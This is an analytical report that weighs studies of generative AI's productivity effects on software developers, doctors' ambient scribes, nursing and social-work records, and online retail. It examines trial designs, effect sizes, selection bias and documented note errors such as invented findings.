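The largest reported gains, such as Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code, come from companies that sell the tools. Their reports deserve attention because the companies keep detailed records and their engineers have used the newest tools longest. But they also profit when customers believe the gains are large, and they choose which figures to publish.

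The share of code that AI writes is often cited, but it is a poor guide to productivity. Daniotti et al. estimate the share at 29%, and note that Microsoft and Amazon have claimed similar figures, but that level of use was associated with only 3.6% more commits. At the customer-support company, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests while output did not quite double. The share measures how much of the typing AI has taken over, and developers can spend the time they save on specifying and checking.

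Microsoft has published more than most companies. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who estimated the 24% gain from command-line agents described above, explained their method and acknowledged that merging a pull request is not the same as delivering value. They did not measure the effect on reviewers' time. Everyone they studied works for Microsoft, which has a stake in the result, so a replication elsewhere would add more than a larger sample from the same company.

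Their paper also considers cost, which output per hour leaves out. It cites a *Fortune* report that the heaviest AI user at Meta used 281 billion tokens in 30 days. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and at the model's lowest price the bill could have passed $1.4 million. Few engineers use nearly that much, but employers have to weigh the price of the tool against the hours it saves.

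To make its claim convincing, an AI company could give a new tool to randomly chosen teams a few months before the rest and register in advance which outcome it will count. That outcome should come from the end of the process, such as working features released or the time from request to release, together with the number of faults users find. The hours counted should include those of reviewers, testers and anyone who repairs the code later. Outside researchers would also need access to the underlying records, as they had in the study of the customer-support company, which supplied the data and took no part in the analysis.

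Microsoft may have accidentally created a partial test. Soon after the study ended in April 2026, it announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to its own Copilot CLI. Researchers could compare these engineers' output before and after the switch with that of colleagues who had used Copilot CLI throughout. Because management rather than the engineers chose the switch, this would be a fairer test of the two tools than the one Microsoft has published. It would not show how much either tool adds over having no agent.

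## Doctors' notes and ambient scribes

A software team gains less than its coders do because somebody still has to review and test the code. The gain from writing doctors' notes faster is limited in a similar way, because software can't do the conversation and examination that come before the note. Researchers have measured doctors' notes far more closely than the records that nurses and social workers write. Record systems make this easy by logging how long a clinician spends in each part of a patient's file. In the United States, doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on notes for every eight hours of patient care.

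### From conversation to signed note

To use an ambient scribe, the clinician tells the patient about the recording, gets consent and starts an app, often on a phone. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft note. The clinician then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, taking responsibility for its contents.

According to a trial registration on the website Syfrah, the scribe Nabla transcribes the conversation with its own speech software, passes the transcript to language models such as GPT-4 and stores no audio. A clinician who doubts a line in the draft therefore can't replay the conversation. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Stanford, Microsoft's scribe, DAX Copilot, fills in the note's history of the illness, physical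 examination, results, and assessment and plan within minutes.

The scribe takes over most of the typing. The clinician still has to question, listen to and examine the patient, make decisions and explain them, order tests, write prescriptions and answer messages. Because the recording contains only sound, the clinician also has to say examination findings aloud or add them afterwards.

### Two randomised trials

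Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA to DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 and covered 14 specialties. Compared with the control group, physicians using Nabla cut their time in notes by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%), and those using DAX cut theirs by 1.7% (95% confidence interval from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise).

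UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 with Nabla, a saving of 41 seconds. The control group, which had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster, so the trial supports attributing only about 23 seconds to Nabla. A pre-post study would have attributed all 41. For a physician with 20 patients a day, a 23-second saving per note adds up to less than eight minutes.

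Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of their visits, so the 9.5% fall is the effect of having access to it. Dividing that fall by the share of visits, as in the Copilot trials, suggests a fall of about 32% in the visits where they used Nabla, with an interval from about 6% to 58%. This assumes that having the app made no difference in their other visits. Low use can't explain the weaker result for DAX, which physicians used in slightly more visits (33.5%). The gap between the products is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance, and vendors keep updating both, so I would not choose between them on this trial alone.

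Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report a trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. In a stepped-wedge design, the researchers randomly split 66 clinicians into three waves, which started using a scribe called Abridge at six-week intervals. Clinicians still waiting to start served as the comparison.

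The main outcomes came from a well-being questionnaire. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that a combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62). The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant under the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing two main outcomes.

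Clinicians also spent 0.36 fewer hours a day on notes, or about 22 minutes. UW Health's press release, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, puts the saving in documentation time at 30 minutes. That matches the trial's estimate for work outside normal hours, which was much less reliable. It fell from 0.50 hours to 0.19 and lost its statistical significance when the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations. Removing outliers barely changed the saving on notes.

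The larger saving in Wisconsin may be partly due to who took part. Only clinicians willing to use the tool could join, and the typical participant used it for 71% of notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA.

### Five health systems

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got access to an ambient scribe between June 2023 and August 2025. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare them with colleagues who had no access at the time. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95% interval 13.7 to 18.3), a fall of 10%. Their total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, or 3%, and their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. They saw 0.49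 more patients a week, a rise of 1.7%.

Clinicians saved more time on notes than in the record system as a whole. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the freed time checking drafts, reading earlier records and answering patients' messages.

Before using scribes, adopters spent 3.53 hours in the record system outside scheduled time for every eight scheduled hours, so those eight hours took at least 11.5 hours of work. Notes took 2.68 of those hours, or about 23%. A scribe that cuts note time by 10% therefore saves roughly 2.3% of working time, and one that eliminated it would save about 23%. Most of the 16 minutes saved seem to fall within scheduled hours, when the clinician is at work anyway, so they raise productivity only if the clinic sees more patients or gives better care.

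The 1.7% rise in visits is relative to the comparison group. Average weekly visits fell in both groups during the study, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 in the comparison group.

Across specialties, the clinicians who saved the most time did not gain the most visits. Adopters in primary care saved 26.9 minutes on notes, but their visits rose by only 0.18 a week, which is compatible with no change. Adopters in medical specialties saved 12.5 minutes and saw 0.67 more patients. Residents (doctors in training) saved the most time and gained the most visits, but only 37 of them had a scribe. An extra visit requires a free slot and a patient to fill it, and none of the five systems made clinicians book more patients in return for the scribe.

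Adopters of ambient scribes brought in about $167 more a month in fees for patient visits. Some of the increase may come from fuller notes that justify a higher billing code for the same visit, which raises revenue but not output. UCSF raises the same question about an earlier study of scribes and billing at its own health system.

At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe. The estimates were similar when the researchers used only future adopters as the comparison group, which is good evidence against the simplest form of selection bias. But clinicians may still have signed up when their paperwork was unusually bad and would have improved anyway. Selection bias can be more obvious in smaller pilots. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* (Stults, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the Californian provider Sutter Health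 hand-picked 100 users, including clinical leaders and champions of medical software.

Only about a third of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits. Those clinicians saved 27.3 minutes on notes and saw one more patient a week. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, Rotenstein stresses the value of helping clinicians become comfortable enough to use the tool often. That may be right, but the frequent users chose to use it that much, so training may bring reluctant colleagues a smaller gain.

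### In the emergency department

Emergency physicians are constantly interrupted and can't predict who will come in next, so results from scheduled clinics may not apply to them. Preiksaitis and colleagues analysed 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department, handled by 100 physicians between February 2025 and March 2026. Physicians spent 72.6 fewer seconds per visit on notes when they used an ambient scribe, a fall of 28%, after adjustment for the patient's age, urgency, number of diagnoses and care area. They spent nine seconds more on notes after the shift, perhaps because some finished editing at home.

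The researchers point out that saving 73 seconds on each of 20 patients would add up to 24 minutes a shift. But the physicians used the scribe in only 18.2% of visits, so the average saving is between four and five minutes a shift.

Physicians also chose which visits to record, and they tended to choose easier ones. The patients in recorded visits were younger and less seriously ill, and 30% of them saw the physician by video, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers found little difference in tasks a scribe should not affect, such as entering orders, which makes it less likely that easy cases explain the whole saving. They also randomly reshuffled which of each physician's visits counted as scribe visits, and the effect vanished. This is weaker support than they suggest, because reshuffling would also remove an effect caused by easy cases.

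The analysis left out visits with a human scribe, a person who writes the note for the physician. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a pilot in another emergency department in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. Replacing a human scribe with AI saves the hospital the scribe's wages, but the physician does more of the work. At UW Health, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 after the AI scribe spread, and costs fell by $4.4 million. These savings may be a clearer productivity gain than any change in visits, unless physicians' extra time cancels them out.

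### Why a simulation found 69%

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure from a mock clinic in Toronto. The researchers filmed nine primary care physicians who each saw four patients played by members of the team, two with a scribe and two without. Documentation took up 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a fall of 69%.

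The result differs from those in real clinics mostly because of what the researchers counted. The 69% figure covers typing, handwriting and pasting the draft into the record. It leaves out scrolling, which rose from 10 seconds to 40, and the 29 seconds of waiting for the draft. After the conversation ended, physicians took 209 seconds to finish the note with the scribe and 155 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The whole visit lasted 861 seconds with the scribe and 923 without it, a 7% fall that could easily be due to chance.

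The scribe did remove 194 seconds of typing during the visit itself. But a physician who normally types while the patient talks won't finish sooner by not typing, because the patient still has as much to say. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, found the same in a real hospital in Singapore, where trained observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians. With a scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.5, and clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the consultation, up from 70%. Neither the length of the consultation nor the total time per patient changed significantly. Tan and Heng conclude that scribes shift effort towards the patient but do not speed up the clinic.

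The mock clinic also made for an easier comparison, because physicians working without the scribe could not use the text shortcuts that save typing in ordinary practice. In the UW Health trial, 85% of the clinicians were already using templates before it began. The mock clinic's patients came in the same order each time, and physicians used the scribe for the second and fourth, so some of the saving may reflect practice or a simpler case. Physicians also used the scribe whenever the researchers told them to, while those in real clinics often leave it off.

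| Study | Setting | How often clinicians used the scribe | Fall in time on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Mock clinic, 9 physicians | Every assigned visit | 69% (typing, writing and pasting only) |
| Preiksaitis and colleagues | Emergency department, 100 physicians | 18.2% of visits | 28% in visits with the scribe |
| Tan and Heng | Hospital clinic, 9 clinicians | Every scribe session observed | 15% |
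| Rotenstein and colleagues | Five health systems, 1,809 adopters | At least half of visits for a third of adopters | 10% across all adopters |
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Randomised trial, UCLA | 29.5% of visits | 9.5% across all visits |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | Randomised trial, UCLA | 33.5% of visits | 1.7%, not significant |

### Errors in the notes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the resulting 565 notes. An AI model flagged possible errors and dropped those it rated unimportant. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute the rest, and a third model settled any disagreement. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld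 all 12 in another sample.

Some of the errors were dangerous. Two of the three products invented physical examinations when writing up telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the draft recorded an aspirin allergy. A hospital could then withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. The scribes had no access to patient records, and that access might have prevented the invented names and dates. Excluding those two kinds of error, the rate was 24.8%.

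The error rate also depends heavily on how strictly the notes are judged. When Fox and colleagues used models to recheck a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard the models had to apply. An error rate in a sales brochure therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

Clinicians also make mistakes in their own notes. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Comparisons of overall quality conflict. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes and found that the AI notes scored higher on average, 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, but were slightly less accurate. In a larger comparison of eleven products that Fox and colleagues cite, thirty blinded raters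 scored AI notes below human ones on every measure.

These rates apply to drafts. The clinician's check should remove many of the errors, but nobody in these studies measured how many remained after signing. Physicians in the UCLA trial said they "occasionally" noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and reported one mild safety event. Omissions are hard to catch because the clinician has to remember what is missing. A hurried check also makes the measured time saving look larger, as it did for Lijo's careless analyst. The saving at Stanford was 73 seconds a note, so one extra error in every 50 signed notes would cancel it if each error took an average of an hour to correct, before counting any harm to the patient.

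Longer notes can also make more work for everyone who reads them later, which the writer's time log doesn't include. Stanford's notes were about 690 characters shorter with the scribe, but Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which notes got longer.

### Lower burnout as a benefit in itself

Supporters of scribes can reply that the tools should be judged by whether they make the job bearable, not by the minutes they save. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore 'Joy' in Medicine* presents them this way. Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, surveyed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe.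 The survey had no control group, but both randomised trials point the same way. At UCLA, scores for burnout and task load improved about as much with DAX as with Nabla, although DAX saved no measurable time. Clinicians may value being able to look at the patient, or not having to remember the details until evening.

The clinicians knew they had the tool, however, and most had wanted it, so some of the improvement may reflect hope or gratitude. Their sense of how much time they saved is also unreliable, as it was for METR's programmers. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic, while logs showed that the heaviest users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. That pilot found no significant change in burnout, and a meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting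 With AI*, estimates that the effect in a new setting could plausibly be zero.

I think the reply is right about value, and the trials suggest that clinicians who want the tool probably do get a real short-term improvement. But that improvement would raise productivity only if tired clinicians made fewer mistakes or stayed in their jobs longer. Burnout is associated with resignations, and in interviews after the UW Health trial, nearly all of the ten participants said that losing the scribe would disappoint them or make them consider leaving. The UCLA trial lasted two months and the UW Health trial 24 weeks, which is too short to show whether fewer people resign. A health system that buys scribes to keep its staff should count departures and sick days for a year or more, and compare them with those of clinicians who are still waiting for the tool.

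## Nursing, home care and social work

An AI scribe for doctors drafts one note from one conversation, while nurses and care aides record small events throughout a shift, such as a meal eaten or a dressing changed, and social workers write long assessments after a visit. Most studies of AI tools for these nursing, care and social work records have no comparison group.

### How much of the week goes on records

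Schwabe (2026), in *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, cites an estimate that documentation takes about 30% of nurses' working time. Observers for that study followed nurses in German care homes and measured 54 minutes of documentation in an eight-hour morning shift, or 11%. The 30% estimate is based partly on a study of hospital wards, including intensive care, where patients need much closer monitoring. An employer who applied it to a care home would overestimate the possible gain almost threefold.

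Social workers spend far more of their week at a desk. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) cites a survey of 350 social workers by the British Association of Social Workers (BASW). Respondents worked an average of 45 hours a week, including 11 face to face with children and families and 29 on a computer or doing paperwork. A tool that eliminated all 29 hours would save 64% of the week, but no recording tool comes close to that, because those hours include anything done on a computer. BASW ran the survey for a campaign to give social workers more time with families, and respondents estimated their own hours. Even so, a social worker has much more to gain from a writing tool than a care-home nurse does.

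### Dictated records in German nursing homes

Schwabe's study tested voize, a smartphone app that nurses dictate to. Speech-recognition software turns their words into text, and specialised language models match the text to the resident's planned care and sort it into the right fields of the record. The nurse then checks and approves the entry. The app mostly organises what the nurse said and composes little text, so the results may not apply to tools that write a whole report.

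Between September 2024 and July 2025, observers followed 52 registered nurses from 14 homes through a full morning shift and timed every documentation task. About eight weeks after the app arrived, they followed the 44 nurses still in the study through a second full morning shift. They observed about 770 hours of work in total.

Documentation time fell from 53.9 minutes a shift to 39.1. After adjustment for the nurses' age, gender and use of paper or a computer, the saving was 15 minutes (95% confidence interval 8 to 22). That is 28% of documentation time but 3.1% of an eight-hour shift. If the nurses filled those minutes with equally useful work, their output per hour would rise by about 3.2%. Scribes saved doctors in five American health systems a similar amount, 16 minutes per eight hours.

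Almost all of the time saved was on writing. Entering records took 13 fewer minutes and jotting notes took two fewer, while looking things up and checking entries took about two minutes more. Carrying the app around saved little time, because logging in, waiting for a computer and walking to it had taken only 2.2 minutes a shift.

Time savings varied widely around the average. A quarter of the nurses saved more than 22 minutes, but another quarter saved less than three minutes or took longer. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the observers saw each nurse on only one shift before and one after, and nobody recorded how many residents the nurse had that day. Three quarters of the nurses said they used the app daily, but only 18 of the 44 called it their main way of documenting.

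Schwabe describes the result as an association because this was a pre-post study. The nurses were volunteers in homes that had already chosen the app. Managers reported no other major changes in how staff kept records, which makes other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The vendor employed Schwabe and all the observers who did the timing. It hired the observers for the study and paid them no bonus for a good result, and Charité, Berlin's university hospital, trained them. But they knew whether the app was in use, and nobody measured how closely two observers would agree on the same shift. Registering the study plan in advance, as the researchers did, can't prevent an observer from stopping the clock a little early.

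The true saving may also be smaller because the observers counted the time nurses spent disinfecting their phones only when it was directly part of documentation. Part of the saving may have come from nurses writing less. Nobody audited the records, but the nurses rated them as less complete than before (2.8 out of 5, down from 3.3) and lower in quality (3.0, down from 3.4). Neither fall was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the 13 comparisons they had made.

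The nurses estimated that the app saved them 31 minutes, twice what the observers measured. They overestimated their documentation time before the app arrived, at 67 minutes, and slightly underestimated it afterwards, at 36. This gap is useful for judging studies that rely only on workers' own estimates.

### Hand-over notes in Taiwan

At the end of a shift, a hospital nurse writes a summary of each patient for the next nurse. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three Taiwanese hospitals introduced in October 2024. It collects a patient's test results, scans, surgery and wound records from the hospital's computer systems. Unlike the German app, it also writes text for the nurse, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft the summary. The nurse then edits and confirms the draft.

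The hospitals' logs cover more than 100,000 hand-overs a month. The average time per patient fell from about 3.9 minutes in September to about two minutes in the following three months. The researchers' statistical model puts the saving at 63 seconds per patient, and they don't explain why this is so much smaller than the fall in the average. A nurse typically hands over five to seven patients, so saves between five and 14 minutes a shift, or 1% to 3% of eight hours. The nurse still has to explain each patient to the colleague taking over.

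Chen and colleagues had only one month of data from before the tool was introduced and no comparison hospital without it. Their logs also can't be used to measure how long nurses spent checking drafts. The reported time for generating a draft is about 15% of the reported time for reviewing it in every hospital, shift and month, which would be very unlikely if the system had timed the two steps separately.

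The researchers' estimate of 474 to 981 hours saved a month looks too low, because it counts each patient once a month, while nurses write a new summary every shift. At 63 seconds per hand-over, the tool would have saved almost 1,900 hours across the 106,863 hand-overs in October. Google charged about $1,870 for that month, or roughly a dollar for each hour saved. The researchers point out that the hospitals would save money only by cutting overtime or staff.

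Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. The logs don't show whether an edit corrected an error or only reworded a sentence. During testing, the model sometimes made up an average body temperature that appeared nowhere in the patient's record. The team told it not to add values and had nurses check every draft, but judged the remaining risk unacceptable. The system now shows temperature, pulse and other vital signs directly from the record. Other hospitals could do the same, since displaying recorded values doesn't require a language model.

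### Recording care as it happens

Dictation still takes the nurse's time, so a more ambitious tool would record conversations during care. In *From Generic to Personalized*, Kletter and Koeszegi (2026) built one and ran it in a residential care home for 22 weeks. A care worker wore a recorder, and software transcribed the conversation and drafted a daily report on the resident.

Two care workers rated 17 of the reports, and one of them rated 12 of those. On average they judged 76% of the content usable. The main fault was that the software confused the speakers and put details about the care worker in the resident's report. This happened because the recorder was on the care worker's clothes, residents tended to speak softly, and rooms were noisy. A doctor's consulting room is quieter, and conversation there is mostly about the patient's health, whereas a care worker and a resident may chat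 about their families during a wash.

One report was generated without a transcript because the computer ran out of memory during transcription. With nothing to summarise, the language model produced general statements, such as that the resident had no pain and no change of mood. The care worker rated the report 4 out of 5, called 90% of it usable and left a positive comment. The report contained no obvious mistake, but it would have recorded no pain even if the resident had been in pain that day.

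Kletter and Koeszegi suggest that many care workers write in a second language and may hesitate to change polished text. They propose that the software occasionally prompt the care worker with a question about the visit before accepting a report. Answering would take up some of the time saved, and the study did not measure how much time that was.

### Social workers and Magic Notes

British councils have quickly adopted AI scribes for social workers. The most widely used, Magic Notes, records a meeting and drafts a summary, case notes and suggested actions in a format the council has agreed. Its maker, Beam, claims more than 100 local authorities and 50,000 users in an article published by the trade association techUK (2025). Kent County Council went from a pilot with 29 practitioners to more than 1,000 users.

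The largest reported savings come from small pilots. In September 2025 Somerset Council announced the results of a trial with 20 staff. Social workers and other practitioners reported saving about 11 hours a week, a quarter of the working week in the BASW survey, and office support staff reported saving five. The announcement doesn't mention a comparison group or indicate that anyone timed the work. If the practitioners overestimated as much as the German nurses did, their true saving would be between five and six hours, which would still be a large gain.

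Two researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, carried out a better-known evaluation of an AI tool for adult social care. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* reports that it covered 91 staff in the English councils of Swindon, Barnet and Camden between April and September 2024, and that the researchers interviewed 11 of them. Social Care Today's *AI is allowing social workers to escape from behind the desk* (2025) reports that the researchers also analysed data on more than 900 recordings, and that the tool halved paperwork. Staff gave it an average rating of 4.26 out of 5.

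The evaluation covers more people than Somerset's pilot and a wider range of experiences. Staff complained about misspelt names, repetition and assumptions about a client's needs, and some found editing slow. The evaluation is still good evidence that social workers liked Magic Notes. But Beam commissioned it and it included only people who had the tool, so it is weak evidence of how many hours Magic Notes saved.

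The most precise times came from Swindon's own trial. The average assessment conversation, in which a social worker finds out what care a person needs, fell from 90 minutes to 35, and the follow-up notes fell from four hours to an hour and a half. The combined cut is 62%, close to the 63% reported in Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024). Of the 205 minutes saved, 55 came from the conversation. Some of those may have been pauses for typing. But if time with the client is part of the service, a shorter conversation is a loss to set against the saving on notes, and the 63% figure includes it as a gain.

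| Setting | Who estimated the saving | Time saved | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German care homes | Observers employed by the vendor | 15 minutes a shift | 3% |
| Taiwanese hospitals | Computer logs | 5 to 14 minutes a shift | 1% to 3% |
| Somerset, children's social care | Staff | 11 hours a week | 24%, if they worked 45 hours |

Social workers spend a larger share of their time on paperwork, which explains some of the gap between the last row and the others. The method of measurement probably explains some of the rest. A council could find out how much the method explains by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams first and comparing when each team completes its assessments.

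### False entries in care records

Saving time on a draft is of little use if the record is wrong, since a council may use it to decide whether a child stays at home. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish authorities in 2025. Most were enthusiastic, but the institute's Imogen Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice* that they also described serious mistakes they had caught in drafts. Some drafts contained gibberish, and some contained false warnings that a person had suicidal thoughts. The charity CARE (2026) reports that in some cases such false warnings reached official records.

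Interviews can't show how often this happens, and social workers' own notes contain mistakes too. Parker accepts that AI drafts may turn out to be as good as an overstretched social worker's notes, or better. But a false report of suicidal thoughts, unlike a forgotten detail, can set off an unnecessary intervention.

The interviews also showed that some social workers spent a few minutes checking a draft and others spent hours, although all took full responsibility for the result. An average time saving therefore combines both groups, and those who check hastily will appear to gain most, like Lijo's careless analyst. The councils' own evaluations are unlikely to show this. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the institute calls current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch".

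Hoskins and van Ark point out that a council's productivity in social care depends heavily on which care it chooses for each person, because a place in a care home costs much more than help at home. A better assessment that lets one person stay at home safely could be worth more than many hours of faster typing, and a faulty one could cost as much. Counting the hours saved on assessments does not capture either effect.

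### Home care aides

No trial seems to have measured how generative AI changes a home care aide's output. Vendors offer many tools, and the National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026), a review for American home care agencies, matches them to 40 responsibilities of aides and their employers. It found "very few examples of rigorous, independent evaluations", and the examples it gives are far removed from an aide's daily work.

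Many of the tools classify or predict rather than generate content, including watches that detect falls, sensors that learn a client's movements and programs that forecast staffing needs. For note-taking, the review points to a Microsoft product for doctors and nurses and says that similar tools "could be adapted" for home care. The studies it cites measured outcomes for clients. One found that an automatic pill dispenser helped people take their medicines correctly, and a trial of a companion chatbot found that it reduced anxiety by 30% to 35%, compared with 45% to 50% for ordinary therapy. Either tool might make an aide's visit easier, but neither study measured that.

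*Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026) reports how seven migrant workers who care for older people in Singapore responded to a chatbot for talking through difficult moments. The study can help improve the chatbot's design, but it was not meant to measure how much work carers get done. Studies of AI in nursing are not much stronger as a group. In a review that Hoskins and van Ark cite, 83% of the studies relied on data collected in laboratory conditions.

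Scheduling looks the most promising, because software can shorten the paid travel between visits. An aide who makes six half-hour visits, each with 20 minutes' travel, works five hours. If a better route cuts the travel to 15 minutes, the same visits take four and a half hours, and output per hour rises by 11%. A note-writing tool could not match that for an aide who spends half an hour a day on records. But route planning is mostly a job for older kinds of software. Hoskins and van Ark also warn that a program that minimises travel may send a different carer every day. The client then has to explain everything again, which makes visits longer and reduces trust. An agency that tests such a tool should count how many different aides each client sees, as well as the miles saved.

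### Whether more time with residents is productivity

If the German nurses spent all 15 minutes talking to residents, the home would have the same residents and the same staff working the same hours. The number of residents per hour worked would not change, although the residents would be better off.

One way to capture the difference is to count time with the client as output. This is reasonable for company and conversation, where the time is the service, but it works badly for physical tasks and for gathering information. An aide whose hoist keeps jamming spends longer with the resident without providing more care, and a social worker who needs three visits to learn what a colleague learns in one would appear three times as productive. Employers also pay for this time, so if all of it counted as output, an aide could not become more productive by working faster.

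Hoskins and van Ark trace public services along a chain from money to staff, activities and results for the people served. Extra minutes with a resident are an activity, and they count as a gain only if they improve the results. Hoskins and van Ark measure total benefit by multiplying the number of people served by their average score on the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit. If a home keeps its 50 residents and the average score rises from 0.80 to 0.82, output rises by 2.5% with no change in hours. But if a nurse with 15 residents divides an extra 15 minutes among them, each gets one more minute, which would hardly change the score.

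An evaluator can at least find out whether residents get the time a tool saves. Researchers have long measured care time without AI. In *The work pattern of personal care workers in two Australian nursing homes* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2012), observers followed care workers and sorted what they did into 58 activities. In *Determinants of received care time among Finnish home care clients*, care workers in 17 home care units and 44 assisted living facilities logged their own tasks on paper, and the researchers linked the logs to data on the clients. Using the same methods before and after some homes adopt a tool, and over the same period in homes that don't, would show how many of the saved minutes reach residents. Schwabe's observers timed only documentation, so nobody knows how the German nurses used the 15 minutes they saved. They may have spent some of it on breaks, which care-home nurses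 often miss.

Raising productivity is even harder in childcare, because many countries limit the number of children per adult. A nursery that uses a chatbot to write its daily messages to parents can't then assign more children to each worker, so any gain has to come from better care or lower administrative costs.

Social workers worry about what will happen to the time AI saves, because they can take on more clients. BASW asks whether that time will go to relationships with clients or to bigger caseloads. Most of the social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed said they had so far decided for themselves how to use the time. Research in Practice concludes that assumptions about how it is used need closer examination.

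Staff may take some of the gain as shorter hours. McLean (2026), in *AI tool helping social workers in Dumfries and Galloway manage workloads*, reports that social workers in that part of Scotland averaged 44.65 hours a week on 36-hour contracts and that a transcription tool now saves them nine. If that figure is right and the whole saving goes to shorter hours, they do the same work in 35.65 hours, and output per hour worked rises by 25%. Output per contracted hour stays the same, and clients see no difference. This would still be a real productivity gain, and a fair one, since much of social workers' overtime in Britain is unpaid.

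A council can also use the productivity gain to save money. According to CIPFA's *Solihull Metropolitan Borough Council*, Solihull set a £50,000 savings target for its use of Magic Notes and also expected more capacity and better staff wellbeing. It could achieve all three, but it can use each hour saved for only one of them. If the council leaves a post unfilled because the tool has freed 36 hours a week, those hours are no longer available for visits.

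## Retail and customer service

Retailers record every sale, but it is hard to tell how much each worker contributed to it. An online order may involve no employee until a warehouse worker packs it, a support agent's work is a typed conversation, and a shop assistant spends much of the day on tasks that sales figures don't record. Generative AI affects these jobs very differently, though headlines about AI in retail often treat them as one.

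### Selling online

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven randomised experiments that a large online marketplace ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform connects mostly small sellers with buyers in more than 100 countries. Each experiment added generative AI to one part of the business for a random group of shoppers, or in one case products, and changed nothing for the rest. Managers had picked the parts they thought most promising, so the results probably overstate the benefit of the average use of AI in retail.

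Five of the experiments have detailed sales records.

| What AI did | What the control group got | Change in sales | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before purchase | A message that no service was available | +16.3% | 5.0% to 27.5% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | Basic translation | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% |
| Wrote product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | +2.1% | 0.4% to 3.8% |
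| Wrote phone notifications | Staff-written notifications | +1.6% | −4.8% to 8.0% |
| Rewrote titles of Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% | −12.3% to 3.3% |

The size of the gain depended largely on what the AI replaced. The platform kept its few human agents for people who had already bought something, so the chatbot was compared with no service. In a separate comparison with human agents, sales were 3.7% higher with the chatbot, with a confidence interval of about −6% to 14%. Fang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot matched human service, but it could also have been somewhat worse. When people took over the questions the chatbot couldn't resolve, sales were 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

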